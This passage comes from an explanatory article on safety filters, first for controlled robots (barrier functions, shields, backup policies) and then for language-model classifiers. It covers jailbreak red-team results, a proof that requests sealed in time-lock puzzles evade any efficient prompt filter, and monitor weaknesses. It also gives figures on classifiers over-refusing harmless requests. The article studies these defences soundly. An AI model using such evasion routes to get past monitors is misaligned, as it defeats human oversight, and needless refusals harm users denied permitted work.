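where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If h fell as fast as this rule allows, it would equal its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

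Suppose a robot's position is x, its action u is its velocity, and it must not go past x = 1. The margin is h = 1 − x, and it changes at the rate −u. The condition becomes −u ≥ −α(1 − x), or

u ≤ α(1 − x).

At x = 0.8 with α = 2, the highest permitted velocity is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the policy outputs 1.0, the filter applies 0.4, and if it outputs 0.3, the filter changes nothing. At x = 1 the limit is 0. If something has pushed the robot to x = 1.1, the limit is −0.2, so the robot must move back. A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier. At x = 0.8, α = 0.5 allows a velocity of only 0.1, while α = 10 allows 2.

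When the robot can move in several directions, the filter outputs the permitted action closest to the requested one. If the requested velocity is (1, 0.5) and a wall limits the first component to 0.4, the filter outputs (0.4, 0.5), and the robot continues along the wall.

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously. If the controller holds each action for a full second, a velocity of 0.4 takes the robot from 0.8 to 1.2. In this example, α times the interval between updates must be at most 1, so with α = 2 the robot needs an update at least every half second. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that an additional error remains for curved boundaries but vanishes as the interval shrinks.

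When several limits apply at once, the filter finds the closest permitted action by solving a small optimization problem, called a quadratic program, at every step. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) warn that the solver may not finish in time and may make numerical errors. They derive an explicit formula for this action that works for any number of limits. The formula depends on which limits the solution touches, so the solver has to run only when that set of limits changes.

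Finding a suitable barrier function h is often harder than using it, and designers often cannot write one down. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) surveys methods that learn h from data instead. If the learned function is wrong, the filter enforces the wrong boundary.

### Shields, predictive filters and backup policies

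For a system with a finite number of states, the designer can compute the safe set by working backwards from the unsafe states. Suppose a robot moves along four squares, A to D. D is a hole, and C is ice on which the robot always slides into D. The designer marks D as unsafe, and then C, because no action there avoids D. The resulting filter, called a shield, blocks the step from B to C, which SafeAdapt's one-step labels would permit. Building a shield requires knowing every state that each action can lead to, but not the probabilities or the rewards.

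A predictive filter plans at every step instead of computing a safe set in advance. It needs a model of the system, the limits on the actions, a planning horizon and a small terminal set in which a known controller can keep the system safe. Before each action, it looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies all constraints, leaves the system in the terminal set and starts as close as possible to the action the policy proposes.

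If such a plan exists at one step and the model is exact, one exists at every later step. After the first action, the rest of the old plan is still valid, and adding one action from the terminal controller restores its full length. The terminal set can be small and cautious because the plans extend safety to every state from which the system can reach that set in time.

A backup filter uses simulation to check whether the system could still switch safely to a single backup policy supplied by the designer, such as pulling over and stopping, so it doesn't need to search over action sequences. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three versions in simulation. In the first test, a robot had to pass through a narrow hallway while an obstacle twice as fast as the robot kept sweeping through it. The backup policy was to hide in a pocket at the side. In the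 second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane, and the backup policy was to change to another lane.

| Method | What it requires before leaving the policy alone | Hallway: time with policy unchanged | Hallway: goal reached | Motorway: time with policy unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | The policy's action keeps the backup manoeuvre possible with enough margin | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
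| Model predictive shielding | The backup policy is safe after one more short interval | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | The backup policy is safe after some longer stretch | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. On the motorway, both methods moved the car out of a clear lane. Both check whether the car could retreat almost immediately, not whether it could safely continue. gatekeeper also checks whether a later retreat would work, so it allows the robot to pass through states from which an immediate retreat would fail.

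These percentages are averages over five trials with designed obstacles, so they may not apply to other tasks. All three methods depend on the model and the quality of the backup policy. A poor backup policy makes the recoverable set small, so the filter intervenes far more often than necessary.

### When no safe action is left

Limits that are reasonable individually can be impossible to satisfy together. In the earlier example, the robot is at x = 0.8 with α = 2, and the wall ahead limits its speed to 0.4. If a gate behind it is at 0.7 and advances at a speed of 1, the robot must move at 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 or faster to stay clear of the gate. Mestres and colleagues note that designers can merge several barrier functions into one, but this may shrink the safe set and still does not guarantee a solution. Their formula assumes that a solution exists.

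A predictive filter can fail in the same way if a gust moves the system to a state from which no plan reaches the terminal set. The optimization then has no solution, and the filter has no action to apply. Robust versions plan for disturbances up to a known size, but a larger one can still cause this failure. Model error can also make a filter let unsafe actions through without the warning that a failed optimization gives, as in the lane example, where the filter assumed the wrong growth factor.

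Wabersich and Zeilinger add a recovery mechanism for states without a valid plan. Their filter first calculates the smallest constraint violation that any plan would need, then permits only that violation. Allowing violations ensures that the filter always has an action to apply, but on its own it might never bring the system back. They therefore tighten the constraints for later steps of the plan and place a control barrier function at its end. They prove that, with these additions, the required violation shrinks from step to step and the system returns to the set where the original filter works. The guarantee covers only recovery, so the system may still hit something on the way.

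### Filters that trap the system

A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from doing its task. Suppose a robot should return to (0, 0), but a round obstacle with radius 1 and centre (2, 0) is in the way. The policy sets the robot's velocity to (−k₁x, −k₂y), which would bring it to the target for any positive k₁ and k₂ if there were no obstacle. A robot that starts at (4, 0) drives straight to the obstacle's edge at (3, 0). There, the policy's velocity points directly into the obstacle, so the filter reduces it to zero and the robot stops.

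A small sideways push frees the robot under some policies but not others. If the push moves the robot along the obstacle's edge by a small angle φ, then φ changes at the rate (3k₁ − k₂)φ. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the angle grows and the robot slides around the obstacle. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5, the angle shrinks because the policy pulls the robot back to the straight line faster than the curved edge deflects it. The stopping point is then stable, and robots from a whole region of starting positions end up there.

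In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) call such points undesired equilibria. Filters can also make the system repeat the same loop forever, which is called a limit cycle, or move away without limit. With a linear controller and a single round obstacle, every choice of gains leaves at least one undesired equilibrium, and the best possible result is a single unstable one. The filter's guarantee holds in all these cases, because the robot never enters the obstacle.

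### Classifiers as filters for language models

None of these methods carries over directly to a chatbot, because nobody has equations that predict what a reply will cause. The filter is usually a separate learned classifier that scores the prompt, the reply or both and blocks them if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers measure the share of harmful requests the classifier misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks, but they have no proof of safety. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other.

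Even a small false-refusal rate matters, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier catches 90% of them. If it also refuses 1% of harmless requests, then out of every million requests it correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses about 10,000. At a false-refusal rate of 0.05%, it still wrongly refuses about 500. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) therefore argues that the share of harmful requests caught at a fixed, low false-positive rate matters more than a score that combines both kinds of error.

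*Conf-Guard* (2026) reports such figures for Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards over several turns of conversation. The classifier did not see the earlier turns. Conf-Guard applies a conformal method, a form of statistical calibration, to the classifier's scores. The table shows the share of attacks missed on one dataset.

| Harmless requests refused | Llama Guard 3, prompts only | With Conf-Guard, prompts only | With Conf-Guard, prompts and replies |
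|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 88.8% | 84.3% |
| 5% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
| 10% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| 15% | 65.2% | 62.9% | 57.3% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of 7 to 10 percentage points, so some of the differences between columns are uncertain. In every column, however, the filter misses more than half of the attacks even when it refuses 15% of harmless requests.

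Filters work much better on plainly worded requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 harmful requests and only 1 of 100 ordinary harmless ones. It also blocked 10 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they are easy to mistake for harmful ones. WildGuard, another classifier, blocked all 100 harmful requests, but also 13 of the ordinary harmless ones and 78 of the easily mistaken ones. Blocking every harmful request in a test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, unless it also lets similar harmless requests through.

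*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results from tests of four systems that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An attack counted as a success if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Cost is relative to the first system.

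| System | Successes and attempts | Share of user traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier first, a larger one for suspicious cases | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe first, then the probe and a classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

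A probe is a simple formula applied to signals that the protected model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In the last system, it sent only about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier that needs more compute. Anthropic's first published version, from 2025, refused 0.38% of traffic and increased compute by 23%.

The savings are clear, but the ranking by robustness is uncertain, because one success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the observed rates of the other three systems. Experts outside the main test also found attacks on the third system that worked for all the questions, although finding them took considerable effort and automated tools. These figures come from people who were searching for weaknesses, so they do not measure how often the systems miss ordinary harmful requests.

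A filter's speed can matter as much as the amount of computation it uses. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* notes that a filter on a robot must decide within one control step. A classifier that first writes about a hundred tokens of reasoning may take too long. A small classifier that reads the text once needs about a hundredth as much computation per call.

Developers have to choose a deployed filter's threshold without knowing its true miss rate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, a less capable model handles the request, much as a backup policy would. The company expected many false positives at launch and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it reduced these blocks by about 85% in August 2026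 while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. We cannot tell from the reduction alone whether more harmful requests now get through.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one known technique in more than 99% of cases, but this result does not show how well it would block techniques that nobody has tried yet. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, and it acknowledged that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses.

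### What cryptography rules out

Better classifiers cannot solve the problem in every case. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter exists. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can seal quickly but that take a long computation to open. In outline:

1. A prompt that looks ordinary contains a harmful request sealed in such a puzzle.
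2. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and follow the request.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model, so it cannot open the puzzle. It also cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.
4. The filter must therefore either let the harmful prompt through or refuse innocent ones as well.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internals. It applies to a model built to find and follow the hidden requests. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour is contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Other theorems cover filters with any practical amount of computing time, if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

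Ball and colleagues' result for outputs is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter can compute for longer than the model. But it also relies on a constructed definition of harm, in which an output is harmful because of hidden content that no efficient filter can detect, much as a business plan might have damaging effects that nobody can recognize before trying it. They note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to judge from the text.

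Some filters rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it. If a watermark in a text can survive the edits such a filter is allowed to make, a hidden request can survive them too.

The paper concludes that safety requires access to a model's internals, but its theorems prove only that some models defeat every efficient external filter. The theorems about prompts do not cover a service that accepts only a short list of prompts, and the main one does not cover a filter that uses as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the model, but a filter may have enough computing time and still lack the model's skill at the task. Probes avoid one of the theorems' assumptions because they read a model's internals, though this does not prove that they work.

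### Training with the filter switched on

Developers can run the filter during training as well as when the policy is in use, to prevent accidents while the policy explores. However, the policy may then come to depend on the filter. At x = 0.8 in the wall example, the filter outputs 0.4 whether the policy requests a velocity of 0.4, 1.0 or 5.0. All three requests earn the same reward, so training does not steer the policy toward the safe one.

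Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the reward to discourage requests that the filter has to change. One part of the penalty is the amount by which the request breaks the barrier condition. The other grows with the distance between the requested and filtered actions. For a request of 1.0 at x = 0.8, the first part is −0.6 and the second, with their settings for the navigation task, is about −0.76, so the total is about −1.36 before weighting. A request of 0.4 incurs no penalty.

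They trained policies to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal, then tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter in use | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy with no safety training. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the safe behaviour that remained, because the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is too small to be reliable. The filter's contribution was clearer under random disturbances to the robot's motion, where the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of environments without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with only the penalty.

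Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles and climbed 30-centimetre steps, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. They prefer to leave the filter out on real hardware because noisy sensors make its calculations unreliable, although this gives up the filter's guarantee. In the navigation test, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

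The table also shows that a filter can hide the loss of safe behaviour. The two filtered policies appear equally good, at 98.8% and 99.0%, but without the filter they differ by 54 percentage points. If further training made a policy lose its safe behaviour, as in the continual-learning experiments, the filtered results might hardly change. Developers can detect the loss by testing the policy without the filter or by recording how often the filter intervenes.

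The same problem arises in tests of chatbots, which often count refusals by the filter and the model together. Zhang and colleagues separated them by looking for the filter's fixed refusal message. When the filter, WildGuard, received harmful requests in the disguised form a user would send, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The filter therefore accounted for 41% to 45% of refusals. This share rose to 99% when the researchers gave the filter the undisguised request, which some evaluations provide but no deployed filter would receive, and it fell to 0% when the request was in an image, because WildGuard accepts only text.

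In another test with images, a protected system refused 91 of 100 requests although its filter blocked none. A filter can also block so many requests that the total number stopped barely changes when the model no longer refuses any. Suppose a filter blocks 98 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses one of the other two. If fine-tuning then removes every refusal the model would have made, the total falls only from 99 to 98.

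If the reward used to train a language model includes a classifier's output, optimization can exploit the classifier's errors, just as it exploits those of a reward model. The classifier would then be a less reliable filter for that policy.

### Optimizing the policy and the filter together

Chen and colleagues trained the controller and safety filter together to reduce the trapping problem. Their method adjusts the controller's gains, the barrier parameter α and the weights that define the "closest" permitted action. It simulates the filtered system from many starting points and lowers a cost that grows with the robot's distance from the target, which penalizes paths that stop at an obstacle.

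The method also limits the parameters, so training can reach only gains that would bring the system to the target even without the filter. Chen and colleagues describe this set of gains with a change of variables like the one Mohammadi and colleagues used to make the set of stabilizing gains convex. Each update solves a small problem that keeps the new gains in the set. They prove that with small enough steps no update leaves the set, even if the estimated gradient is wrong. Developers can therefore stop training at any time and still have a stabilizing controller.

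They tested the method on three simulated tasks in a plane:

- **Inside a disc:** the original controller had two undesired equilibria, one of them stable. After training, they observed none.
- **Around one round obstacle:** the original controller had a stable undesired equilibrium. After training, the paths suggested that only an unstable one remained.
- **Among five elliptical obstacles:** the original controller had three stable undesired equilibria and one unstable one. After training, all the remaining ones were unstable.

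After training, every simulated path stayed in the safe set and reached the target. The systems were as simple as the robot in the wall example, with velocity as the action and an exactly known model. The evidence that the stable equilibria disappeared also comes from simulated paths, not a theorem.

### What a parameter limit and a filter add to each other

In this example, the parameter limit ensures that the policy leads the robot to the target when the filter is inactive, but only the filter prevents collisions. The filter would not stop an unstable policy from driving the robot away from the target. Neither limit removes the undesired equilibria, and removing them took additional training.

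For language models, a parameter limit could preserve the model's own refusals, and a filter could catch harmful requests that the model still answers. The limit might also help against requests hidden from the filter. The impossibility theorem for prompt filters assumes a model that solves a puzzle in the prompt and follows the request hidden inside, so it would not apply if the admissible set contained no such models. Nobody knows how to construct such a set for a large model.

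Adding a second limit greatly reduces risk only if the two limits fail for different reasons. Suppose each fails to prevent a certain harm in 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of cases. If a shared cause defeats both in 0.5% of cases, they fail together at least 50 times as often.

In control, the most obvious shared cause of failure is the model of the system. In the lane example, the designer used the same growth factor to choose the range of gains and to build the filter, so an error in that factor undermined both. A shared specification has the same effect. If the designer leaves an obstacle off the list used to derive both the admissible set and the barrier function, neither will protect against it.

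Cunningham and colleagues tested how independent the errors of different classifiers are. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get round the safeguards, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, the probe learned from another classifier's labels, and all of them learned the same written rules about dangerous content, so they would probably all miss a kind of harm that those rules leave out.

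A filter that reads the policy's internal signals may share the policy's mistakes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared such monitors with the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. Over the paper's full set of harmless prompts, the monitors did no better than the refusals. This result gives little reason to expect much extra protection from the monitors, although it does not prove that they miss the same requests as the refusals.

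A filter that uses a probe on the policy's activations depends on the policy's weights. Fine-tuning can change the activations that the probe uses, so a single update could weaken both the model's refusals and the filter. A separate classifier does not have this weakness. A limit on parameter updates that kept these activations almost unchanged would protect both the refusals and the probe, but both could fail if the limit did.
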